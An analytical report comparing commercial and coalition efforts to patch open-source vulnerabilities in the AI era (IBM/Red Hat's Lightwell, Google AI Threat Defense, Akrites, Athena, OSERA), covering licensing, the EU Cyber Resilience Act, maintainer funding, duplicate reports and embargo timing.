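Many Java libraries, including Log4j and Netty, use the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone change the code, pass it on, and put different terms on their own changes. So Red Hat could in principle attach stricter terms to its fix for a library than the library's own. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, doesn't let suppliers add restrictions, and anyone who receives a GPL program may pass it on.

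In one of its agreements, Red Hat states that subscription fees pay for services and that the software licences cost nothing. Red Hat (2013) prohibited using those services "in connection with any redistribution of Software". A customer could therefore lose the subscription for sharing code that the software licence allows them to share.

Red Hat's restrictions on source code have caused trouble for open-source developers before. In 2023 it stopped publishing the full source code of its enterprise Linux publicly. The developers of AlmaLinux, a free rebuild of that system, said they understood Red Hat's customer agreements to forbid republishing code from its customer portal, and they changed how they built AlmaLinux.

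The 2013 terms may not apply to Lightwell. Under Red Hat's newer general terms (Red Hat, 2025), a product's own exhibit overrides the general appendix if the two conflict, so Lightwell could have looser or stricter rules. Red Hat does not appear to have published any rules on sharing Lightwell's patches. A bank that cares about this should ask before it signs.

The older terms also make the licences for individual packages perpetual, while the other benefits end with the subscription. If Lightwell works the same way, a bank that cancels could keep running the repaired 2.4 but would get no further fixes.

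Sharing a patch during an embargo also reveals the flaw. A Clearinghouse member presumably promises to keep the report confidential, and it can also promise to keep the patch confidential if the library is Apache-licensed. A ban on sharing a patch to GPL code would be hard to reconcile with the licence. This conflict may rarely arise, because a bank has little to gain from publishing a fix early and could expose its competitors, its suppliers and perhaps itself to attack.

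### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this cooperation a legal duty for manufacturers, meaning companies that put software or connected devices on the EU market under their own name. The duties start on two dates.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer to tell the authorities when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Article 14 doesn't require the manufacturer to send anything to upstream maintainers.

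From 11 December 2027, Article 13(6) requires a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with them.

Article 13(6) has no exception for fixes that suit only an old version, so it may be broader than Red Hat's promise about "applicable" fixes. Red Hat is a manufacturer of the software it sells in Europe, and the Act covers software components sold separately, so it probably applies to Lightwell's packages. If it does, Red Hat might have to send the maintainers its patch for 2.4 even if they don't want it.

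The Act doesn't settle the argument about early access, however. Article 13(6) sets no deadline in days for sharing a fix. The Act also lets a manufacturer, in justified cases, delay publishing details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the update. This is close to Hicks's position, although it concerns the manufacturer's own users. A manufacturer could meet its duty to report without breaking an embargo by telling the maintainers privately.

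The Act probably doesn't cover most of a bank's software, because software the bank builds for itself, such as a payment system, is not a product on the market. It could cover a phone app the bank offers to customers.

Volunteers who don't make money from their project are not manufacturers, so the Act doesn't oblige them to review what they receive. But they may receive many more reports, because if 50 manufacturers find the same flaw in a library, each has to report it. A clearinghouse could help maintainers by combining those 50 reports into one, if the authorities accept a joint report.

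### Money for maintainers

IBM and Red Hat do not appear to have announced any payments to the maintainers of the libraries that Lightwell repairs. According to Red Hat's *Open source participation guidelines*, the company supports communities primarily through participation, including code contributions. Red Hat also employs many developers who work on upstream projects. This support can be very valuable, but it doesn't pay volunteers outside the company for the time they spend reviewing Lightwell patches.

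Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* announced $12.5 million from Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI to help maintainers deal with AI-driven threats. The sum is small for five such companies and equals 0.25% of IBM's $5 billion pledge, but it is meant for the people who have to do the reviewing. Hicks says Red Hat is working with Alpha-Omega, one of the two groups managing that money, to improve upstream projects, though he didn't mention a contribution.

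Maintainers seem to have said very little publicly about Lightwell. Their complaints in 2026 were mostly about the volume of AI-generated reports from any source. Nobody who maintains an affected library appears to have said whether Lightwell's patches are good, arrive early enough, or save more time than they take. Many of the people who could best answer may still be under embargo.

If IBM wanted to pay for reviews, it could do so cheaply. Suppose it offered $100 an hour for eight hours on each of the 400 flaws:

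400 × 8 × $100 = $320,000

That is less than a third of what Krishna said one customer pays for a year of Lightwell.

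## Google AI Threat Defense, launched a day earlier

A bank considering a Lightwell subscription can also buy help with vulnerabilities from the large cloud companies. Google Cloud launched Google AI Threat Defense on 27 May 2026, the day before IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell. Both products use AI to find and fix flaws. Lightwell repairs open-source packages, whereas Google's product also covers the bank's own code, cloud settings and the accounts that can reach its data.

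Google built the product from four parts. Gemini, its family of AI models, and frontier models from other developers do the reasoning. Wiz, a security company that Google bought for $32 billion in March, maps what a customer runs in the cloud and which parts outsiders can reach. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, writes fixes for flawed code. Mandiant contributes its experience of responding to attacks.

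### The four stages

In *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (2026), Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, sets out four stages: prepare, scan and prioritise, remediate, and monitor.

In the prepare stage, the customer reduces what attackers can reach. Wiz lists the exposed applications and accounts, and an AI agent called Red Agent simulates attacks on them to find which weaknesses an intruder could exploit. deSouza says sensitive systems should not be open to the internet, even if they have the latest patches. This is good advice because it also helps against flaws nobody has found yet.

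Next, AI models scan the customer's code. Running the best models over everything would be slow and expensive, so cheaper models do the broad scan and frontier models examine the riskiest systems, such as login code and anything that faces the internet. Google recommends using several models because each finds flaws that others miss. Wiz then ranks the results by whether an attacker could reach the flawed code and how much damage an attack would do. If a customer suddenly has more serious flaws than it can handle, Mandiant helps it plan a response.

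To fix a flaw, another Wiz agent, Green Agent, identifies the code repository that contains it and the developer responsible. It then sends a plan to CodeMender, which writes and tests the patch, according to Google Cloud's *AI Threat Defense*. The platform also records which model produced each patch and when, which would help if one model's patches later turned out to be faulty.

The monitoring stage is for attacks that get through anyway. AI agents look for and investigate suspicious activity on the customer's networks and accounts. Google also supplies hardened container images (ready-made bundles of software for running an application), which it rebuilds and signs every day.

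### How CodeMender fixes code

Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025 as a research project and opened a public preview on 21 July 2026. It works on Java, Python, C, C++ and several other languages. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe how it works:

1. CodeMender scans the code for likely flaws.
2. It writes an exploit for each one and runs it in a sandbox that the customer controls, to confirm that the flaw is real.
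3. It writes a patch, tests it, and has a language model judge whether the change would disrupt existing features.
4. A developer reviews the changed lines and decides whether to accept them.

This resembles the process behind Lightwell's patches, except that the customer's developers, not Red Hat's engineers, approve the result. A bank's developer may be better than a Red Hat engineer at noticing that a patch changes how a payment system behaves, but probably knows much less about an open-source library's code.

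CodeMender was still in preview in November. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google had added human checks before the agent writes files or runs commands on a local computer. Customers could also save money by scanning only the files that had changed since the last scan. After the preview, Google plans to charge by the amount of text the models process, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*.

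### Most of the published results are about finding flaws

Google has published few numbers on how well CodeMender's patches work. The most useful is the 72 fixes that major open-source projects accepted during the research phase, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Maintainers can reject a patch, so this is better evidence of quality than IBM's own count of 400. But Google doesn't appear to have said how many patches maintainers rejected, or to have updated the total.

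Thales, a French defence and technology company, tried CodeMender through the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes the program as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners. Thales told Google that its early evaluation showed "the potential to reduce vulnerability discovery time by over 95%". The figure covers only discovery, and Thales is a business partner of Google as well as a customer.

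The other number comes from Morgan Stanley, which worked with Google Cloud and Wiz. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2026), deSouza writes that the bank cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Those times give a smaller reduction, since 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds:

1 − 90 / 2,700 ≈ 96.7%

A 99.9% cut would bring the time below three seconds. Even a 96.7% cut is a big improvement, but it applies to how quickly the bank notices a threat, so it isn't evidence about patches.

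AI agents also scan every code change that Google deploys on its own infrastructure and stop hundreds of vulnerabilities a month, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). Catching a flaw before release is much easier than repairing a library that a bank pinned years ago, because nothing depends on the flawed code yet.

Google's newer models also seem to be better at finding flaws than at fixing them. Plumb (2026) reports in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, from September, scored 86.2% on CyberGym, which tests reproducing known vulnerabilities, but 47.2% on CWE-Bench, which tests patching. The patching test may be harder, though. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding flaws and demonstrating attacks on them, compared with the 69.8% OpenAI reported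 for its own security model in June. Google is offering Carbon only to vetted defenders at first, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*.

Researchers at the password manager company 1Password tested patches from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model on six complex vulnerabilities. Both models had a low success rate, according to Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The patches often blocked only some of the routes to a flaw, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. The study used hard cases and didn't include CodeMender, but it gives Google's customers good reason to take the developer's review seriously.

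### One flaw in a shared library

Suppose a bank has 40 applications that still use version 2.4 of the archive-unpacking library from the earlier example, and the library's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.1.1. Three of the applications accept archives from customers over the internet, and the other 37 are internal.

Google's product starts from the bank's systems. Wiz should identify the three exposed applications, and Red Agent might confirm the danger by uploading a specially made archive to one of them. The bank could switch off uploads that same day. Green Agent would then find the developers responsible and request a fix from CodeMender.

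The form of that fix is less clear because the flaw is in somebody else's library. CodeMender could add a check to the bank's own code to reject dangerous file names before they reach the library, but each application would need its own check. It could help the bank move to 3.1.1, although `file-import` 5.2 in the statement importer works only with version 2. Or it could patch a private copy of 2.4, which the bank would have to maintain. Google's launch post says the product can determine which dependencies need to change together, but doesn't work through a case like this.

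Lightwell starts with the library. Red Hat publishes and maintains version `2.4.rhlw-00001`, which all 40 applications can use after a small change to their build files. But Lightwell isn't designed to work out which three applications an attacker can reach, so a bank with a long patch queue could spend its first month on internal ones.

| | Google AI Threat Defense | Lightwell |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the bank's own code? | Yes | No |
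| Ranks applications by what attackers can reach? | Yes | Not part of the offer |
| Repair for version 2.4 | CodeMender may propose one | Red Hat supplies one if it covers the library |
| Who maintains that repair | The bank | Red Hat |
| Who reviews the AI's patch | The bank's developers | Red Hat's engineers |

The bank's choice may also depend on where its applications run. Wiz works with all the major clouds, but the analysts Montenegro and Ashley (2026) warn in *Can Google’s AI Threat Defense Set the Pace for Enterprise Cyber Defense?* that automatic repairs may work fully only in Google's cloud. A repaired Java package works wherever the original did. The analysts also say that companies will need records tying each AI-written patch to the model, instructions and tests behind it. Red Hat's attestations already record how it built each package.

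### Where a company might use both

A large bank could sensibly buy both. It could use Wiz to identify the three exposed applications and install Lightwell's repaired library in those before the other 37. CodeMender could fix flaws in the bank's own code, which Lightwell doesn't cover. If CodeMender found an unpublished flaw in an open-source library, the bank could submit it to the Clearinghouse instead of maintaining a private fix. Before buying, the bank should check that Wiz recognises Red Hat's version numbers.

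Some companies already have links to both products. Morgan Stanley is one of Lightwell's eleven early adopters. Deloitte helps customers install Google's product and is also Lightwell's "integration collaborator" (Deloitte, 2026).

The two compete more directly in sending fixes to open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service, tests these projects by feeding them unusual inputs. In July, Google connected it to CodeMender so that maintainers of C and C++ projects could receive a proposed patch with the report of a memory-safety flaw. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google engineers review each patch during the beta, that projects can opt out, and that Google sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code.

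No paying customer gets these patches before the maintainers do, which avoids the main objection to Lightwell. The two projects overlap little for now because Lightwell has concentrated on Java. If IBM and Google expand into each other's languages, a maintainer could receive two different patches for the same flaw.

### Four commercial launches in under six weeks

OpenAI was the first of the four to respond to Mythos, with Daybreak on 11 May. Daybreak combines OpenAI's models with a code-scanning tool called Codex Security and a network of partners that now includes IBM and Wiz. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, while software had classified over 500,000 as fixed.

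Google followed on 27 May and IBM on 28 May. On 17 June AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced Continuum, which takes in a customer's backlog of vulnerabilities, ranks them and recommends fixes. AWS extended it to cover malicious open-source packages on 1 December, according to *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026).

These were all commercial products, unlike shared efforts such as Akrites and Athena.

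### Do attacks now outpace human patching?

The vendors give similar reasons for urgency. At the launch, deSouza wrote that "human-speed vulnerability management is no longer a viable strategy". AWS cited Mythos, and OpenAI said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them.

One of deSouza's figures is weaker than it looks. He writes that the handoff between the first and second stages of an attack used to take eight hours and now takes 22 seconds, and attributes this to AI agents. Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* shows that Mandiant's 22-second figure dates from March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The figure also measures what attackers do after they have broken in, so it supports monitoring more than faster patching.

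Google has since produced more relevant evidence. In July, deSouza reported the first known case of a zero-day exploit built entirely with AI, which Google disrupted before the attackers could use it. In September, Google Cloud's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the defence, but it also has unusually good data on attacks.

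Attackers are probably getting faster, and many companies probably patch too slowly, but that doesn't mean people can be removed from the process. Google has developers approve every CodeMender patch, and approving a good patch takes a developer far less time than writing one. AWS goes further by letting customers automate more repairs as they gain confidence.

### How much was new

A more sceptical explanation for the rush is that the companies renamed products they already had. This is partly true of all four.

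| Product | What existed before | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Codex Security, in preview since March | A wider partner network and, in June, the full version of a security model for vetted defenders |
| Google AI Threat Defense | Wiz, Mandiant and CodeMender | Connections between them, and customer access to CodeMender |
| Lightwell | Red Hat's backports for its own products | Repaired versions of independent libraries |
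| AWS Continuum | AWS Security Agent, which tested applications and scanned code | Ranking and fixing a customer's whole backlog |

The sceptics had a strong case against Google in May. Wiz had already introduced its three agents in March and April, and customers would only be testing CodeMender. Montenegro and Ashley thought the launch mattered more for what Google had chosen to connect than for any single capability, and said the real test was whether the parts would work together. In July, Google still listed Wiz's ability to call CodeMender for a scan as "coming soon".

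The case is weaker now that customers can use CodeMender, even in preview. A tool that finds the right developer and provides a tested patch would save a bank a lot of work, whether or not Google already owned the tool's components. Lightwell also relies on an old method, but the repaired packages in its catalogue are new, and a bank can install one without buying an entire security platform.

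## Akrites and Athena, two shared efforts to fix open source

Within a month of Lightwell's announcement, two coalitions had formed in which companies share the flaws they find, whereas a bank that subscribes to Lightwell or buys Google's product deals with a single supplier. Chainguard, which sells secured copies of open-source software, launched Athena in mid-June 2026. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit behind Linux and many other projects, launched Akrites on 25 June.

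Akrites and Athena both keep a flaw secret while engineers prepare a fix. Akrites focuses on getting that fix into the original project. Athena also gives its members repaired software before the public hears about the flaw, which makes it more like Lightwell.

### How Akrites handles a report

The Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members. They include the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, several security companies, and large users of open source such as Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. IBM, Red Hat and Chainguard all joined.

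The members share a Security Incident Response Team (SIRT), a group that checks reported flaws and coordinates the repairs. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation is also Akrites' chief technology officer, and he described its process to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. For the flawed archive library, it would go like this:

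1. Somebody reports the flaw and supplies a patch.
2. The response team ranks the report, using lists of priorities that the members define. Reports from Lightwell and Athena go near the top.
3. The team tests the exploit and the patch.
4. With help from an AI model, it merges the report with any others about the same flaw.
5. It sets an embargo that follows the library's own disclosure policy.
6. Its engineers send the patch to the maintainers for review.
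7. Akrites publishes the details once the embargo has ended and the maintainers have accepted the patch.

The last step leaves a gap, because Robinson's outline doesn't cover a maintainer who never answers.

The first step is unusually strict because reporters "must submit a patch", according to Robinson. This should keep out many careless AI-written reports, but it also keeps out companies that can find flaws and can't fix them. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, told Poireault that banks had approached the company with this problem. Athena and Lightwell both offer to write the patches for them.

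Francis Perron, who directs the response team, made a similar promise to maintainers in *Re* (Perron, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. By default, Akrites will confirm a flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before disclosing anything to a project. Perron also wants to involve maintainers early in writing the fixes and to use bigger projects' existing reporting processes.

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version. The job could become enormous. Robinson estimates that 16% to 40% of open-source projects are abandoned or retired but still in use, though Akrites would take on only the critical ones.

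Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, is providing seed money, but the launch announcement gave no amount. Members pay a fee that depends on their tier (Associate, General or Premier) and lend between one and ten engineers each. For the 19 founders, that comes to

19 × 1 = 19 engineers at least

19 × 10 = 190 engineers at most

Even 190 is less than 1% of the 20,000 that IBM has promised for Lightwell. The comparison is a little unfair to Akrites, which asks other people to write the first patch and doesn't promise to maintain old versions.

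### What Akrites has done since June

By August Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the Akrites platform builds on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's system for coordinating disclosures. Akrites added AI tools that spot duplicates and write patches. Before opening the platform, Akrites planned to have its members' experts audit it and try to break in, which seems wise because the platform will store so many unpatched flaws.

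Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites does not appear to have confirmed that it did, or to have published a count of accepted patches. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* still describes Akrites as "spinning up" its response team. The page's latest news item is from 5 November, but Chainguard may not have updated that sentence.

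Robinson said the system could produce "dozens to hundreds of new patches a day". If each patch took two hours, the low end of his estimate for handling a report, 100 patches would fill the working day of 25 maintainers. A well-tested patch should take less time than a bare report, but maintainers' time could still easily limit how much Akrites achieves.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who strongly criticised Anthropic's results, is sceptical here too. He told Poireault that launching and publicising a shared project is far easier than coordinating disclosures on a large scale, and that public disclosures will show whether it works. Akrites has few public disclosures to show so far.

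### How Athena merges and batches reports

Athena began with more than two dozen organisations, including BNY, JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare. Many members can use Mythos through Project Glasswing or OpenAI's models through Daybreak, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

A member submits a flaw through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges it with any reports of the same flaw, works out when the flaw entered the code, and checks whether the project's newest code already fixes it. If the maintainers of the archive library had quietly fixed the flaw in 3.1.1, for example, nobody would need to report it to them, and Chainguard would only have to adapt the maintainers' fix for 2.4.

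Chainguard then deals with all the findings in a library together. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour run of Mythos in which Athena confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one project, most of which let an attacker run code without logging in. (The article has the same title as a September post by Chainguard, so this is probably the company's own account.) A bank that gets the fixes in one batch has to test that library once, instead of a dozen times.

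Batching also means that the fix for the first flaw has to wait for the others, and if the new version breaks something, the bank has more changes to search through. Chainguard overstates the benefit when it says that batching "ensures scanners stay quiet" after a more capable model arrives. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had with an earlier model, so next year's models may reveal flaws in a library that looks clean today.

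Chainguard rebuilds the repaired library as a private, hardened version and offers it to members for 30 days before disclosure. A bank that needs 40 days to install a fix would still be running the vulnerable version for ten days after disclosure.

Meanwhile, Athena's security partners receive the details and write network filters and other temporary defences. Chainguard makes a good argument for this. A rural water plant or a small hospital may run the same library as a big bank but have nobody to patch it, and a filter run by its network provider could protect it without its having to do anything. The drawback is that more companies know about the flaw. By July, security companies were the largest group of partners in Athena, according to Chainguard (2026).

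### What Athena's 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches count

At the launch, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches across 500 projects. He expected the first coordinated disclosures "in about a month", according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026).

A finding is something a member submitted. Several findings can describe the same flaw, and some may not describe a flaw at all. There were ten findings for every patch, but one patch can settle several findings, so the ratio doesn't mean that nine in ten flaws were still open.

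Most of the 2,000 patches were fixes that Chainguard had prepared but the public projects' maintainers had not yet accepted, because Athena's coordinated disclosures had not started. In this respect the count resembles IBM's count of 400 "remediated" flaws more than the count of 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard.

Three weeks later Chainguard reported more than 40,000, which it called "findings" in one place and "vulnerabilities" in another. It classed 42% as high or critical and said attackers could reach 86% over a network, but it didn't say who had made these ratings. Its page now gives a different measure, 21,175 "validated zero days". If these come from the same pile, the share that Chainguard has validated is at most

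21,175 / 40,000 ≈ 53%

and probably lower, since members have presumably submitted more since July. The rest could be duplicates, false alarms or reports that nobody has checked yet.

Disclosures began on 28 September, more than three months after the launch instead of one month. Chainguard had finished some of the patches by mid-June, so either members had them for much longer than the promised 30 days, or Chainguard held them back from everyone. Chainguard does not appear to have explained the delay.

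### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell compared

| | Akrites | Athena | Lightwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit a flaw? | Members and outside finders, if they supply a patch | Members | Clearinghouse subscribers |
| Who gets the fix first? | The project's maintainers | Members, for 30 days before disclosure | Clearinghouse subscribers |
| Does it patch old versions? | Not promised | Yes | Yes, if Red Hat covers the library |
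| Who pays? | Members, in fees and engineers' time, plus seed money from Alpha-Omega | No membership fee published | Subscribers |
| Who governs it? | The Linux Foundation, with members setting priorities | Chainguard | IBM and Red Hat |

Akrites is the fairest of the three to people who don't pay, because it aims to release fixes to everyone. But its members set the priorities, so a library that matters to JPMorganChase may get attention before one that matters to a small hospital. The engineers they lend will also see unpublished flaws in software that their employers run. Akrites says it puts confidentiality first and uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit who may see information. It is less clear whether a member may use what its engineers learn to protect itself early.

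Akrites' founders promise in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, to measure success by how many systems have installed a patch, not by how many patches they publish. They also promise to support efforts to secure critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit it. That might eventually mean early fixes for banks and power companies, though the letter doesn't say so.

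Athena is shared in that its members pool what they find, but Chainguard runs it and gives members the repaired versions through one of its products, Chainguard Libraries. Other customers of that product get the patches on disclosure day. Chainguard therefore has a commercial interest in Athena much like Red Hat's in Lightwell.

Unlike Red Hat, Chainguard has promised that if a flaw exists only in old versions of a library, it will publish the patch files for everyone on disclosure day. In that case, Lightwell's promise of "applicable" upstream fixes may offer nothing to a company still using version 2.4 without a subscription. A patch file is less convenient than a finished package, because the company has to apply it and build the library itself. If a flaw is in both 2.4 and the current release, the public fix goes to the current release through Akrites, and Chainguard doesn't clearly promise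 a public patch for 2.4.

### Why IBM joined Akrites and still sells Lightwell

IBM and Red Hat have given general reasons for their membership of Akrites. Jamie Thomas, an IBM security executive, said the risk had grown too large for any one organisation. Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, said the company was taking part to strengthen upstream projects. Red Hat also belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a broader group that the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in July. Red Hat describes Lightwell and its own work in such groups as parts of one strategy.

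Red Hat has commercial reasons to belong to Akrites. Akrites fixes the current version of a project and releases the fix for free, while Lightwell sells fixes for older versions. If Akrites gets a fix into version 3.1, Red Hat can adapt it for 2.4 instead of writing one from scratch. Red Hat also has fewer forks to maintain if upstream projects are healthy. As a member, it can help shape disclosure rules that will affect its customers.

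So Lightwell and Akrites mostly complement each other. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat told Poireault that she sees "every effort as additive", and that is probably true of Akrites.

It is harder to accept in Athena's case, because Athena offers banks much the same service as Lightwell. BNY, JPMorganChase and Morgan Stanley are members of Athena and early adopters of Lightwell. A large bank can afford to try both, but over time it may not want to pay two companies to repair the same library.

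A third shared effort competes with Lightwell even more directly. On 26 June FINOS, the Linux Foundation's group for financial companies, announced plans for the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA). Banks would jointly pay to have fixes backported to the old software versions they all use. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot in which the software company Moderne repaired old versions of four critical Java frameworks. Three of the five banks in the pilot (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Royal Bank of Canada) are also early adopters of Lightwell.

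FINOS presents OSERA as an alternative to depending on a single vendor, and warns that separate coalitions and commercial clearinghouses could create "new lock-ins". OSERA's four frameworks are very few compared with Lightwell's thousands of package versions, and it plans to maintain each backport for only 12 or 24 months. A bank that keeps an application for ten years would need something else after that. But if OSERA grows, it could give banks a cheaper source of the fixes they need most, or at least a better negotiating position with Red Hat.

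### Can several clearinghouses avoid duplicating work?

Poireault counts at least five such private efforts announced within two months. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, which is meant to create its own vulnerability clearinghouse. Each effort is intended to reduce duplicate reports, but separate clearinghouses could create new duplicates.

Duplicate reports are already a serious problem. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

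Suppose one bank reports the flaw in the archive library to Lightwell and another reports it to Athena. Red Hat and Chainguard each write a patch for 2.4 and another for 3.1. One company's patches work out where each file will go, and the other's reject any name with two dots in it. The maintainers now have to compare two reports and two incompatible fixes, and the two repaired versions of 2.4 may behave differently.

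The main arrangement to prevent this is to send everything through Akrites. According to SecurityWeek, Chainguard planned from the start to work with the Linux Foundation on a shared response team. Chainguard now says Athena hands its findings to Akrites so that maintainers hear from one partner. OSERA also plans to work with Akrites to send fixes upstream. Robinson expects reports from Lightwell too, but IBM and Red Hat do not appear to have promised to send all of Lightwell's fixes this way. Red Hat has its own contacts with many projects and may prefer to use them. Anthropic and Google, both founding members of Akrites, also run their own programmes for reporting flaws to maintainers.

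A member of the mailing list worried that Akrites would itself become a parallel process. Alan Coopersmith replied that the linux-distros list receives only finished fixes, while Akrites starts with the first report. Perron agreed and said Akrites was already looking at how to fit in with the list. This answers the worry about that list, but the worry about Lightwell and Athena remains because they do overlap.

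Even if every fix passes through Akrites, it catches duplicates only after Red Hat and Chainguard have each written and tested a patch. By then, twice as many people may know about the flaw. The companies could avoid this by telling Akrites about a flaw as soon as they confirm it, but Akrites discourages that by requiring reporters to supply a patch. It would be sensible for Akrites to make an exception for early notices used only to check for duplicates.

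ReversingLabs, a security company that belongs to Athena, warns that a single channel could also become a bottleneck. If Akrites fell behind, fixes from every clearinghouse would wait in the same queue.

The embargoes may also conflict. Suppose Red Hat learns of the flaw on 1 March and plans to publish it 40 days later, on 10 April. Chainguard has a repaired version ready on 5 March and discloses the flaw 30 days later, on 4 April. That disclosure ends the secrecy for everyone, so Lightwell's customers lose six days they were counting on. Akrites could prevent this by setting one date for both groups, if both tell it about the flaw in time.
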